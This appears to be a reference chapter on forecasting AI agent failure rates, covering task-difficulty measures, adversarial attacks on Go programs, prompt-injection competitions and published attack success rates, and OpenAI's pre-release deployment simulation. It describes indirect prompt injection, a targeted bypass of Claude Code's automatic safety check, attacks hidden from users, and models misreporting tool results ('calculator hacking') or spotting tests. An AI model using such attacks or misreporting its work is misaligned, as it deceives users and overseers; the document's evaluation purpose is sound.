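Suppose the random agents find 40 winning shots before a change and 30 after it, and each of the 30 is 0.1 away from its match. The score is (10 + 3)/40, or about 0.33. If they find 50 winning shots after the change instead, the score is (−10 + 4)/50, or −0.12. A negative score means that the change has created more ways to win. (The method also combines the scores for solutions of different lengths.)

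Nikonova and colleagues predicted that a novelty would be easy if it scored 0 or less, medium if it scored up to 0.3, and hard if it scored higher. They then ran several agents designed to handle novelty on more than 1,000 levels for each novelty. The last two columns of the table are this reference's own calculations from the published result for each novelty.

| Predicted difficulty | Novelties | Mean pass rate after the change | Mean change in pass rate | The same without novelties 1 and 3 |
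|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 4 | 39% | −1.3% | −8.3% |
| Medium | 5 | 39% | −10.8% | −10.8% |
| Hard | 3 | 22% | −19.3% | −11.5% |

The agents clearly did worst on the novelties that the method predicted would be hard, but equally well on the easy and medium ones. The change in pass rate is a better test because it accounts for how hard the levels were to begin with, and it follows the predicted order.

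Much of that pattern comes from two novelties. Novelty 1 had the highest score, 0.76, and cut the pass rate by 35%. Novelty 3 scored −0.15 and raised the pass rate by 20%. Across all 12 novelties, the correlation between the score and the loss in pass rate is about 0.70 (also this reference's own calculation). Without novelties 1 and 3, it falls to about 0.26, and the differences between easy, medium and hard nearly disappear.

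The fall in the correlation from 0.70 to 0.26 when the two most extreme novelties are removed shows how little evidence there is that the method can rank ordinary changes. Removing extreme cases usually weakens a correlation, so 0.26 isn't a better estimate than 0.70. The 95% interval runs from about 0.2 to 0.9 with all 12 novelties, and from about −0.4 to 0.8 with the remaining ten. Two of the "medium" novelties cut the pass rate by 17% and 19%, more than two of the three "hard" ones did. Novelty 4 had almost the same score as novelty 3, yet it lowered the pass rate by 5%.

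Nikonova and colleagues concluded that their method had predicted difficulty "with high accuracy" and suggested that more random agents or more levels would improve it. It is safer to conclude that the method can detect a drastic change. That would still be useful, because the most damaging novelties matter most for g.

Two requirements limit the method's use elsewhere. Someone has to think of the novelty and build it into a simulator, so the method can't score unforeseen surprises. Random agents must also succeed sometimes, as they do when a bird fired at random occasionally hits a pig. An agent typing at random would almost never settle a customer's complaint. The furniture shop could replace the random agents with a weak language model, but the scores would then depend partly on that model's abilities.

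### Messy tasks for language-model agents

For language-model agents, researchers have mostly measured difficulty by how long the work takes a person. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, did this at METR, an organization that evaluates AI agents. They gave 170 software and research tasks to a series of models and used skilled professionals' times for most of the tasks as the measure of length. They then fitted the formula

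p = σ(β(log h − log t))

where p is the agent's chance of success and t is the time the task takes a person. The function σ turns any number into a probability, with σ(0) equal to 50%. The agent's *time horizon*, h, is therefore the length of task that it completes half the time, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. For OpenAI's o3, a 2025 model, the horizon was about 110 minutes.

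A deployment usually needs to succeed much more than half the time. Kwa and colleagues found that the task length at which models succeed 80% of the time is four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon. If it is five times shorter, the formula gives a length for 99% success of about one two-hundredth of the 50% horizon, or roughly half a minute for o3. That figure is an extrapolation, and the researchers caution that measuring success rates of 95% or more would require very large sets of tasks with almost no scoring errors.

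Human time also leaves out a lot of what makes a task hard. When Kwa and colleagues read records of failed attempts, they noticed that agents struggled in "messier" environments, where feedback was unclear or the agent had to go looking for information. They drew up 16 messiness factors and counted how many applied to each of the longer tasks. The factors include:

- the task comes from real life and nobody has simplified it;
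- the environment changes even if the agent does nothing;
- a resource runs out, such as a limited number of guesses;
- an early mistake can do permanent damage;
- other agents exploit any weakness;
- the scoring rules are partly hidden;
- the agent has no ready way to check its answer.

At equal length, each extra factor went with a success rate about 8.1 percentage points lower. Of two tasks that take a person an hour, one with six factors would therefore have a success rate about 24 points lower than one with three. The furniture shop's refund agent could easily have six: the work is real, orders change while it reads, it can't easily take back a refund, customers may exploit its mistakes, it has to look things up, and nothing tells it whether a reply is right. (When estimating g, an assessor should leave out customers who exploit mistakes on purpose, because the formula for F counts attacks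 separately.)

The penalty is an average, and messiness explained only about a quarter of the variation in success that task length didn't. The tasks averaged 3.2 messiness factors and none had more than eight, while Kwa and colleagues think that writing a good research paper would have between nine and 15. The penalty can't stay the same up to 15 factors, because the success rate would then be 96 percentage points lower than on the average task, which would make it negative for most agents. Messy tasks also tended to be long, so there was little evidence about short, messy ones such as answering an email.

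One experiment shows that making a task messier can affect people and models differently. The original task was to find a fact in a folder of documents, with a prompt that said "According to the AR report". In a messier version, the researchers gave the files and folders meaningless names and didn't say which document to look in. People then needed 53 minutes instead of 24, but the success rate of OpenAI's o1 model rose from 34% to 50%. The records of the runs show that in the original version, o1 often searched for the exact words "AR report", found nothing because the file called it the "ARA report", and guessed. Without that clue, it searched more widely. There were only about a hundred runs, so part of the gap may still be chance.

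How long a task takes also depends on which human does it. On a few real problems from METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. One job, adding simple comments to ten files, took a maintainer less than five minutes and a contractor about an hour and a half. The models almost never managed it. Across these problems, the models did roughly as well as you would expect from the contractors' times, but worse than you would expect from the maintainers' times. An assessor who asks the shop's most experienced clerk how long a complaint takes to settle may therefore underestimate how hard the task will be for the agent.

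*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) reanalyzes METR's data, which by then covered 228 tasks. Overall, the time a task takes a human was still a good guide to how hard it is for AI, but the relationship had a noticeable kink for tasks of 2 to 30 minutes. Many customer-service tasks probably fall in that range. The paper also recommends plotting the chance of success at every task length, which is more informative than a single horizon and lets an assessor look up the chance of success at the lengths that occur in the deployment.

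### Scoring what each question demands

A task's length and messiness don't show which abilities it calls for. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) scores each question on 18 scales. Eleven cover mental skills such as logical reasoning, five cover fields of knowledge, and the other two cover how unusual the question is and how long it would take a competent person. Each scale runs from 0, for no demand, to 5 or more. For example, a question about where a child will look for a marble that someone moved while she was out might score 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for working with numbers.

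The researchers wrote a description and three examples for every level, and a language model, GPT-4o, scored the questions. Its scores correlated closely with those that five people had agreed on for a sample (0.86 on average). The resulting set, ADeLe ("annotated demand levels"), contains 16,108 questions from 20 existing benchmarks. The work appeared in *Nature* in April 2026, according to Microsoft's *Accelerating Foundation Models Research*.

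To profile a model, a tester runs it on the questions and scores its ability on each scale. The score is the level of demand at which the model succeeds half the time when no other demand is higher. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, for example, scored 4.3 for knowledge of natural science. If there were only four scales, a model with abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 would probably fail a question with demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0, because its ability on the second scale is 2 and the question requires 4.

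To make more precise forecasts, Zhou and colleagues trained a separate statistical model for each of 15 language models. Each statistical model uses a question's scores on the scales, plus a figure for how hard the answer is to guess, to estimate the chance that the language model will answer correctly. They checked the estimates on questions not used in training. The AUC in the table measures how well the estimates separate questions the language model got right from those it got wrong. Calibration error is the average gap between the estimated chance of success and the actual success rate. Both figures give more weight to the stronger language models.

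| Questions to predict | AUC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| From the same tasks as the training questions | 84% | 1 point |
| From tasks left out of the training | 81% | 2 points |
| From whole benchmarks left out of the training | 75% | 4 points |

The researchers also trained a large language model for the same job. It matched the first AUC, but did slightly worse on new tasks (79%) and much worse on new benchmarks. It also took 300 hours of computing for each model it predicted, compared with four seconds for the predictor that uses the scales. Six of the scales were enough to predict nearly as well as all of them.

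This is the best evidence so far that a model's success on unfamiliar questions can be predicted from a description of what the questions demand. It suggests that the furniture shop could estimate g without knowing the right reply to every email, by scoring the unfamiliar emails on the scales and averaging the predicted failure rates. An error of about four points might be acceptable if the shop can tolerate 15% failures, but it would make the estimate useless if the limit were 0.5%. The real error could easily be larger, because a refund job has several steps and differs more from an exam question than one benchmark does from another.

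The scales can also reveal a gap in the tests. Suppose the shop's test emails rarely go above level 2 for understanding other minds, while real emails often reach level 4 because they contain hints and bluffs. Even if the tests cover every topic, they leave out these harder emails, so the environment is more open for this agent than a list of topics suggests. Zhou and colleagues found similar gaps in published benchmarks, including several tests of reasoning about time that contained only a narrow range of difficulty.

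ADeLe's questions are all text, few resemble the work of an agent that acts over many steps, and only around 300 require any real understanding of other minds. It also had too few very hard questions to find the limits of the best models, such as o1. Zhou and colleagues expect better forecasts on new benchmarks once the training questions cover more combinations of demands, but they haven't shown this.

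Some failures come from what a system tends to do rather than what it can do, so even a complete list of abilities wouldn't cover them. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) draws on ADeLe to study these tendencies, or *propensities*. The agent in Anthropic's office shop could presumably work out that selling tungsten cubes below cost loses money, but it sold them anyway when people pressed it. An assessor who considered only the arithmetic would have rated that request easy.

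### Whether a difficulty score outlasts the model

Some people object, with good evidence, that a score based on one generation of models will mislead for the next, because difficulty depends on both the system and the environment. Kwa and colleagues chose their messiness factors partly because current models seemed to struggle with them, and they warn that adjusting for messiness may work less well for much earlier or later models. The scrambled files were harder for people but apparently easier for o1.

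ADeLe's results also changed between generations of models. On questions that require picking out the relevant information or understanding other minds, older models mostly reached their limit around level 4, while models that reason step by step before answering still had some success at the highest levels. An assessor who concluded from GPT-4o's results that such questions were too hard for AI would have been wrong about o1 within months. Forecasts for the reasoning models also lost more accuracy on new benchmarks. Their AUC fell by 5 to 11 points, compared with 1 to 6 for the other models.

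The same tasks tend to be hard for different models. Across METR's tasks, the success rates of any two models had an average correlation of about 0.7. This is partly because long tasks are harder for all of them, but a correlation of 0.38 remained after the researchers controlled for length. Between January 2023 and May 2025, success on tasks of under an hour rose by about 40 percentage points for both the messier and the tidier tasks, so failure rates fell while the gap between the two groups stayed much the same. An old score therefore seems more reliable for ranking situations than for estimating how often a new model will fail in them. However, these models had a lot in common, and the ranking might not hold for a system built very differently.

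Zhou and colleagues reduce the problem by scoring what each question demands separately from what the model can do. When a new model comes out, the tester keeps the questions' scores and measures the new model's abilities. The tester must also relearn how each demand affects the chance of success, but that takes only seconds once the model has answered the questions. An assessor can do the same with any measure of difficulty by recording what the environment demands, then testing each new model against that record before relying on the old failure rates.

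Even a badly outdated score can help an assessor decide which cases to check. Suppose the furniture shop has 80 one-off emails and time to check the agent's replies to 20 of them. An old difficulty score labels 60 emails as easy and 20 as hard, so staff check ten at random from each group and find one wrong reply among the easy emails and three among the hard ones. Scaled up, that is six wrong replies in each group, or 12 out of 80, which gives a rough estimate of 15% for g. If staff had checked only hard emails, they would probably have put g at around 30%. Even if the old score turns out to be meaningless for the new agent, the method is still right on average, because staff choose at random within each group and weight each group by its size. The shop would lose only the extra precision that a good score can provide.

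## Measuring exposure to adversaries

A random check of the agent's replies works because nobody picked the emails to make the agent fail. An attacker who finds the one request in a million that the agent mishandles can keep sending it. The failure rate under attack, h, therefore depends on how easily people can find such requests, which average performance predicts poorly.

### Superhuman Go programs

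KataGo, a free program for the board game Go, plays far better than the best humans. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a second program solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. This adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo, although it loses to most amateurs. It wins by getting KataGo to lose a large ring of stones, a blunder that a human would avoid. Training the adversary took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

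Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the flaw. An estimator based on confidence, such as ATC, would also have missed it, because in a typical loss KataGo rated its chance of winning above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it lost the ring.

Other top Go programs seem to share KataGo's flaw, even though the adversary won only 6.1% and 3.5% of its games against two other superhuman programs. A Go expert on the research team learned the adversary's strategy from the game records, and other players have since used it to beat several top programs by hand.

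KataGo's developers then added examples of the attack to its training. The original adversary won none of 50 games against a version from May 2023, but won 47% of 400 games after more training against the improved program. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defenses: training on more of these examples, nine rounds in which an adversary and KataGo took turns learning to beat each other, and a different type of neural network. New adversaries beat all three. The table gives results for the first two defenses.

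| Defense | Search steps per move | Games the new adversary won |
|---|---|---|
| Examples of the attack, December 2023 version | 512 | 91% |
| Examples of the attack, December 2023 version | 4,096 | 65% |
| More examples, May 2024 version | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and retraining | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and retraining | 65,536 | 42% |

Each row of the table involves a different adversary, so the rows don't isolate the effect of more search. After the nine rounds, KataGo lost only a few percent of its games against the adversaries it had trained with, so a tester who reused them would have thought the problem nearly solved. But the adversary that won 81% of its games needed less than 5% of the computing power used to train the program it beat.

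Something similar happened to a commercial agent in August 2026. Anthropic had commissioned an outside test of Claude Code's Auto Mode, in which the coding agent relies on an automatic safety check instead of asking the user before it runs a command. Heaton (2026), in *The safety number that was zero until someone tried*, reports that the testers ran 72 attack scenarios ten times each and none succeeded. The security researcher Johann Rehberger then designed a targeted attack that worked roughly 60% to 80% of the time in a small sample.

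By the rule of three, 720 clean runs would put the failure rate below 0.42%. If the ten runs of each scenario just repeat one another, the bound is 4.2%. Rehberger's rate is far above both because the rule holds only if the tests have the same mix of cases as actual use, and an attacker chooses that mix.

### What an assessor can count before release

An assessor can count the opportunities for attack, even for attacks that nobody has invented yet. Security engineers begin with a system's *attack surface*, which the National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023) defines as the points where an attacker can try to enter a system, affect it or extract data from it. For a language-model agent, the surface includes every text the agent reads. In a *prompt injection*, an attacker puts instructions into such a text and hopes the agent will follow them. The injection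 is direct if the attacker is the agent's user, and indirect if the instructions are in something the agent reads on a user's behalf, such as an email or a web page.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1, which describes the model's safety tests, treats any agent as exposed if it can read private data and act for the user. It also notes that an attacker doesn't need to choose a victim, because one email sent to a thousand inboxes can affect every agent that summarizes it.

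The table lists five things to find out about any deployment, with invented answers for the furniture shop.

| Question | Refund agent |
|---|---|
| Who can write to anything the agent reads? | The holders of 4,000 accounts with recent orders, anyone who has stolen one of those accounts, and the courier company |
| What could they gain? | Up to $50 without staff approval, another customer's address, or amusement |
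| How many tries do they get? | As many emails as they care to send |
| Do they see the result? | Yes, the agent replies within a minute |
| Can they adapt? | Yes, they can reword a request and tell others what worked |

Adversaries who can see the result of each attempt and adapt to it can search for an attack that works instead of guessing. A spammer who sends one message to a thousand shops and never reads the replies learns nothing from a failure, but a customer who gets an answer every minute can try a better version each time. Of these five answers, the number of tries is the easiest for the shop to change.

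### Repeated attempts

If each try succeeds with probability p and the tries are independent, the chance that at least one of k tries succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

With p = 1% and k = 100, this comes to 63%. If the developer halves p, the chance falls to 39%. If the shop instead allows only ten tries, it falls to just under 10%, so limiting tries can help more than a considerable improvement in the model.

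Real attacks don't follow the formula closely. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, strong attacks on that model succeeded 4.7% of the time with one try, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. Starting from 4.7%, the formula predicts 38% for ten tries and 99% for a hundred.

The likely reason is that some tasks are much harder to attack than others. Suppose half of an agent's tasks are immune to attack and each try on the other half succeeds 2% of the time. The average success rate is 1% per try, but after a hundred tries at each task the attacker has succeeded on only 43% of them. Using an average p therefore makes the formula overestimate the attacker's success when tasks differ in difficulty.

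The formula underestimates the risk when attackers learn, because p then rises with each try. It is also inaccurate when many people copy the same trick, because either nearly all of them succeed or nearly all fail. It is safer to measure the success rate directly, using testers who can see the results and adapt, and giving them as many tries as the deployment will allow.

### Attack competitions

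The largest measurements of this kind come from two public competitions organized by Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security. The organizers offered prizes to anyone who could make language-model agents break their rules in simulated jobs such as shopping, handling medical records or writing software. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou et al., 2025) reports on the first competition, and *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin et al., 2026) reports on the second.

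| | 2025 competition | 2026 report |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Scenarios | 44 | 41 |
| Participants | Almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Attempts | 1.8 million | 272,000 |
| Successful attacks | Over 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Successes per attempt | 3.4% | 3.2% |

Models may have improved between the two competitions despite the similar success rates. The second covered only indirect attacks, which had succeeded in 27.1% of sessions in the first, compared with 5.7% for direct attacks. In most of the second competition's scenarios, an attack also had to stay hidden from the user.

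In the first competition, every model failed in every kind of scenario. When Zou and colleagues reran a selection of the best attacks, most models broke a rule in nearly every scenario within 10 to 100 tries.

In the second, attacks succeeded between 0.5% of the time, against Claude Opus 4.5, and 8.5% of the time, against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants still broke Opus 4.5 at least once in 13 of 37 scenarios (35%), with an average of roughly 320 tries per scenario. A company that expects determined attackers should give more weight to the 35%, since it won't know beforehand whether its own agent's job resembles one of those 13 scenarios.

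Dziemian and colleagues describe their rates as an upper bound for single-message attacks, because participants could see the agent's whole conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for. The rates don't measure how often attacks happen in real use, and they exclude attackers who change their approach over several messages. Most of the models ran without step-by-step reasoning.

Successes rose roughly in proportion to the number of attempts, so the attackers showed no sign of running out of ideas. They also differed in skill. One participant produced a family of 63 nearly identical attacks that together worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. The number of people who can reach a system is therefore an imperfect measure of exposure, because one skilled person may be enough to break it, especially if that person shares the attack.

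#### Whether results carry over between models

Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks on all the models to test whether success against one predicted success against another. That depended on which model the attack had originally beaten. The 44 attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5, the most robust model, worked on 44% to 81% of tries against each of the others. Attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weakest, never worked on Opus 4.5 and worked on 1% of tries against Claude Sonnet 4.5.

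A tester who borrows attacks from published work should therefore use ones that defeated a robust model. The furniture shop learns very little if its agent resists only attacks that worked on weak models. The earlier competition produced a similar pattern. Zou and colleagues add that models from the same developer tend to share weaknesses.

General ability is a much poorer predictor. Among the 13 models, the correlation between scores on a difficult science test and attack success was −0.31, which could easily be chance. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 had almost the same science score, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 4.8% of the time on Kimi K2. An assessor can't assume that a more capable model will be harder to fool.

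### Success rates for 2026 models

Developers now publish attack success rates for many new models. The table below draws on VentureBeat, *Prompt Injection Robustness*, Digital Applied (2026), The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* and Cross's *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (2026). The tests differ, so the table can't be used to rank the models.

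| Model | Test | Success rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February) | Coding, 200 tries | 0% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, one try | 17.8% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, 200 tries | 78.6% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | The same, with extra safeguards | 57.1% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Mythos Preview (April) | Attacks from the 2025 competition, one try | 0.1% | *Prompt Injection Robustness* |
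| Claude Fable 5 (June) | Coding, adaptive attacks | 0.41% | Digital Applied |
| Claude Opus 5 (July) | Web browsing, 129 scenarios | 0% | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan's general test, 15 tries | 2.0% | The Decoder |
| GPT-6 Sol (October) | Direct injection | 0.01% | Cross |
| GPT-6 Sol | Indirect injection | 2.87% | Cross |

Opus 4.6's vulnerability to attack depended heavily on its environment. It resisted every attack while writing code, but most attackers succeeded within 200 tries when it operated a graphical interface. An assessor who assumed the coding result held in every environment would have badly underestimated the risk for an agent that clicks through web pages.

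Resistance to attacks has improved quickly. On Gray Swan's general test, the attack success rate after 15 tries fell from 5.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5. But even after 129 scenarios without a failure, the true failure rate could be as high as 2.3% by the rule of three, and that bound applies only to attacks like those in the test. At a rate of 2.87%, about 29 of every 1,000 hostile messages would get through.

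### Agents that belong to other organizations

The shop's agent may also exchange messages with agents that other organizations run. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, distinguish three arrangements:

- Under *singular governance*, one organization controls every agent.
- Under *federated governance*, several organizations share an environment and agree on rules for it.
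- In *open environments*, agents meet on public infrastructure that no central authority governs.

The deploying organization can fix most problems itself under singular governance, fewer under federated governance, and fewer still in an open environment. The courier's tracking agent falls under federated governance if the shop and the courier have agreed on rules. Customers' own shopping agents belong to the open environment. The shop's operational design domain excludes them, but the shop's agent can't reliably recognize them, so some will get through.

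Another organization's agent can cause failures without being hostile. Reid and colleagues note that language-model agents invent answers, lose track of long tasks and misjudge their own confidence. If the courier's agent reports a late sofa as lost, the refund agent may refund a sofa that arrives the next day. The shop can estimate how often this happens from past tracking messages, and should count such messages among the ordinary kinds of situation in the formula for F. A hostile agent has no stable error rate, because whoever controls it can change its messages as soon as one works.

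Some agents are hard to place in either group. Suppose a shopping agent's owner asks it to get as much money back as possible, and it tries one wording after another and keeps whichever works. The owner may intend no harm, but the shop increasingly receives messages that make the shop's agent give way, so the assessor should count the shopping agent as an adversary. Such software also makes repeated attempts easy, so limits on attempts may have to be much stricter than those that would stop an impatient customer.

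A contract with the courier doesn't remove the risk either. The courier has little reason to cheat, but its agent may copy delivery notes that someone else wrote, and those notes could contain an injection. The assessor's list of who can write text that the deployed agent reads should include the original authors of any text that a trusted partner passes on.

### Whether anyone can forecast attackers

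The competitions measured how often attacks succeed once people try. To estimate a, the hostile share of cases, an assessor also needs to know how many people will try. Records from before release can't show this, because nobody gains anything by fooling an agent that isn't yet handing out refunds. If a thousand shops later adopt the same agent, a trick that works at one could work at all of them, which may attract people who would have ignored a single shop.

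Years without known attacks are weak evidence that a system is safe. The Go program KataGo was in public use for about three years before researchers had a reason to look for its flaw and exploited it. After that, people who had never trained a program could exploit it too. The National Academies expected attacks on AI to evolve rapidly, as attacks on computer networks did in the early 2000s.

After release, defenders can count only the attacks they detect. HEAL Security reports that outside testers spent over 1,000 hours on Claude Fable 5 before its launch without finding a universal way around its safeguards. It also reports that a well-known attacker publicly claimed to have bypassed them within days of the launch. According to SecurityWeek, Anthropic disputed such a claim. Anthropic found that some of the outputs hadn't come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only public information,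 and its review of recent use found no bypass that had produced dangerous content.

That review is some evidence that serious bypasses were rare, but it misses any that the reviewers failed to recognize. This gap is worth taking seriously because participants in the 2026 competition carried out thousands of attacks whose effects users wouldn't have noticed from the agent's reply.

#### Limiting exposure instead

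Some engineers would reply that an assessor doesn't need to predict attackers, because limits on access and spending can restrict what attackers achieve. The National Academies call limiting an adversary's access the first line of defense, and they count limits on how often anyone can send requests as part of it.

The furniture shop could allow one automatic refund per account every 90 days. With 4,000 accounts and a maximum of $50 each, it could lose at most $200,000 in that time, even if every customer cheated and every attempt worked. If it also capped the total of automatic refunds at $1,000 a day, it could lose at most $90,000 over the same 90 days. Neither calculation uses a or h, so neither depends on a forecast.

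This argument is convincing for financial losses, and a spending cap is more dependable than any estimate of how many people will attack. But the cap, like the $50 ceiling on each refund, doesn't limit *F*. To guarantee that *a* stays low, the shop would have to restrict who can write to the agent, which is practical for an internal tool with twenty trusted users but not for a service open to every customer.

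The limits also have to apply to each attacker, not just each account, because someone who steals or opens a hundred accounts gets a hundred times as many tries. An attacker can also use up the daily cap each morning, so that honest customers have to wait for staff. A spending cap doesn't protect against leaking a home address, because the shop can't take the disclosure back. For that risk, the shop needs either strong evidence that h is very low or an agent that can't look up addresses.

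## Rehearsing the deployment before release

Caps on refunds and limits on address lookups also make it safer to try an agent on real work. The methods so far estimate from outside what an environment contains and how hard that will be. An assessor can instead test the system on a sample of the environment before release, where its failures do little harm.

If the sample is random, its failure rate covers ordinary and novel cases together, so the assessor doesn't have to sort cases into kinds or decide which are new. This removes much of the guesswork from the formula for F. The assessor still has to estimate the hostile term separately, because attackers have little reason to take part in a rehearsal.

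### Replaying old conversations through a new model

OpenAI rehearses ChatGPT releases by giving a new model the openings of conversations that users had with the old one. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, call this *deployment simulation*. It works as follows:

1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the old model and remove anything that identifies the user.
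2. Cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages, and have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the replies automatically for kinds of misbehavior that nobody has listed yet, and add any to the list.
4. Have another language model grade every reply for each kind of misbehavior. The share of replies with a given fault is the forecast for that fault after release.
5. After release, apply the same grading to real conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

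Williams and colleagues tested this on about 1.3 million conversations from four of OpenAI's older models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehavior. Eleven involved harmful content, such as hate speech or unsafe advice about self-harm, and most of the others involved deception, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task. The sample left out business customers and conversations with attached files, so the forecasts don't cover them.

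OpenAI already had a set of difficult prompts, taken from real conversations in which earlier models had misbehaved. These prompts cover nine of the kinds of harmful content. Over three releases, each method therefore made 27 predictions of whether a kind would become more or less common. In 13 of these cases, the actual rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of the 13, and the difficult prompts in 7. Three of the six wrong predictions from the prompts concerned extremism, where every model had a failure rate of zero on the prompts, so no change could be detected. For the 14 smaller changes, neither method did much better than guessing, with the simulation right 8 times and the prompts 9 times.

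The forecast rates also followed the actual rates closely, with a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives the median error as a factor of 1.5. The correlation is less impressive than it looks, because some faults are a hundred times as common as others and tend to stay that way from one model to the next. For GPT-5.4 alone, the correlation with the actual rates is 0.88 for the simulation's forecasts and 0.87 for the rates of the previous model, GPT-5.2. (These two figures are this reference's own calculation from the published rates.)

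A formal test gave much the same result. Williams and colleagues fixed their final forecasts for GPT-5.4 after its release but before looking at the outcomes. On 11 of the 20 faults, the simulation was more accurate than assuming no change, but its average score was no better. It was more accurate on 8 of the 11 faults whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but on only 3 of the other 9. Large changes matter most to a developer, but nobody knows before release which faults will change.

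The table shows some of the best and worst forecasts, as rates per 100,000 replies.

| Fault | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing the results of a tool | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Presenting invented facts as true | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
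| "Calculator hacking" | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In calculator hacking, the model does arithmetic with its web browser tool while behaving as if it had run a search. The simulation forecast a large fall in the rate of this behavior, but the rate tripled, to about 21 times the forecast. A developer who could tolerate 10 cases per 100,000 would have released the model with false confidence. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that errors of this size limit how far anyone can rely on the method in its current form.

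The method did better at discovering calculator hacking than at forecasting its rate. The fault first appeared with GPT-5.1, and a simulation run afterwards on older conversations showed that the automatic search would have found it before release. Calculator hacking was the only new kind of misbehavior the researchers know of in these releases, and it was fairly common, so this result doesn't show how well the search finds rare faults. OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure anything rarer than one in 200,000 messages.

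Replaying real conversations also makes it harder for a model to recognize that it is being tested and behave better than usual as a result. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to tell tests from real use, it labeled 5.4% of real conversations, 5.1% of simulated ones, and at least 98.9% of conventional tests as tests.

The same graders judge both the simulated and the real replies, so if they overlook a certain kind of lie in both, the forecast will look accurate in the comparison after release even though both rates are too low.

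### Where the errors came from

A forecast can go wrong because users bring different requests to the new model, or because the simulation doesn't reproduce the conditions of real use. Williams and colleagues separated these two sources of error by first replaying GPT-5.4's own conversations through GPT-5.4. Since the model and the requests are the same, any gap between the rates in that replay and the real ones must come from the simulation. They then measured the effect of changes in what users wrote by comparing this replay with the original one, which used conversations from GPT-5.2's time.

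The simulation caused most of the largest errors. If it had reproduced working conditions perfectly, the biggest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers suspect the main cause was a difference between how their software and the live service generated replies, which they have since fixed. Simulating tools is a harder problem because a web search returns different pages a month later, and a model that OpenAI hasn't yet judged safe shouldn't send real emails or delete real files.

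For coding agents, the researchers used another language model to simulate the tools, and tested this on about 120,000 records of work by OpenAI staff. The simulator could consult the original conversation, a copy of the code from that time, a collection of past tool responses and read-only versions of online services. A judge model then tried to tell which run in each pair was real and which was simulated. These aids raised the share of pairs in which the judge mistook the simulated run for the real one from 11.6% to 49.5%, about what guessing would produce. GPT-5.4 served as both the simulator and the judge, and a different judge might detect differences that GPT-5.4 misses.

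The furniture shop's agent has only a few tools, so the shop could run a simpler rehearsal. The shop could restore the order records to how they were when each email arrived, and send any refunds to a dummy account.

These were successive versions of one chatbot, only months apart, and many of the same people probably used them, so the results don't show that changes in users rarely matter. Even so, the rate of a typical fault varied more from week to week under one model than between one model and the next, which suggests that it is better to replay the most recent conversations available.

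### Environments without earlier traffic

Deployment simulation needs conversations from a similar earlier deployment. A company deploying an AI system in a new environment has no such conversations, even though that is when it most needs a forecast.

Replaying traffic from a different deployment can help if the two deployments are similar. Williams and colleagues also replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent ChatGPT traffic. They correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This is encouraging for outside auditors, who have no access to OpenAI's records. But WildChat consists of conversations with earlier ChatGPT models, so the result is little evidence that chatbot traffic can predict how a model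 will behave in a different kind of deployment, such as a refund desk.

If the furniture shop has never used an agent, the closest data it has is its customers' emails to human staff. It can replay the first email in each exchange to the agent. Later emails are less useful because customers wrote them in response to a person. Even first emails may change once customers know that a program will read them. Some customers will write more curtly, and a few will try to trick the program.

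### Open-world evaluations

Without old traffic, an assessor can give the system a real task in the real environment and watch closely. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* describes the typical features of such a trial:

- it involves live users or services instead of a sealed-off copy;
- the task would take a person days or weeks;
- there are only one or a few tasks;
- people may help the agent past obstacles that have nothing to do with the ability they are testing;
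- people judge the result mainly by reading the agent's records, not from a score.

A trial doesn't need all five to qualify. Anthropic's office shop is one of the paper's examples. The researchers also ran a trial in which Claude Opus 4.6 had to build a simple iPhone app and publish it on Apple's App Store. They knew that agents could write code, and wanted to see whether one could also handle the certificates, forms, privacy policy and review process.

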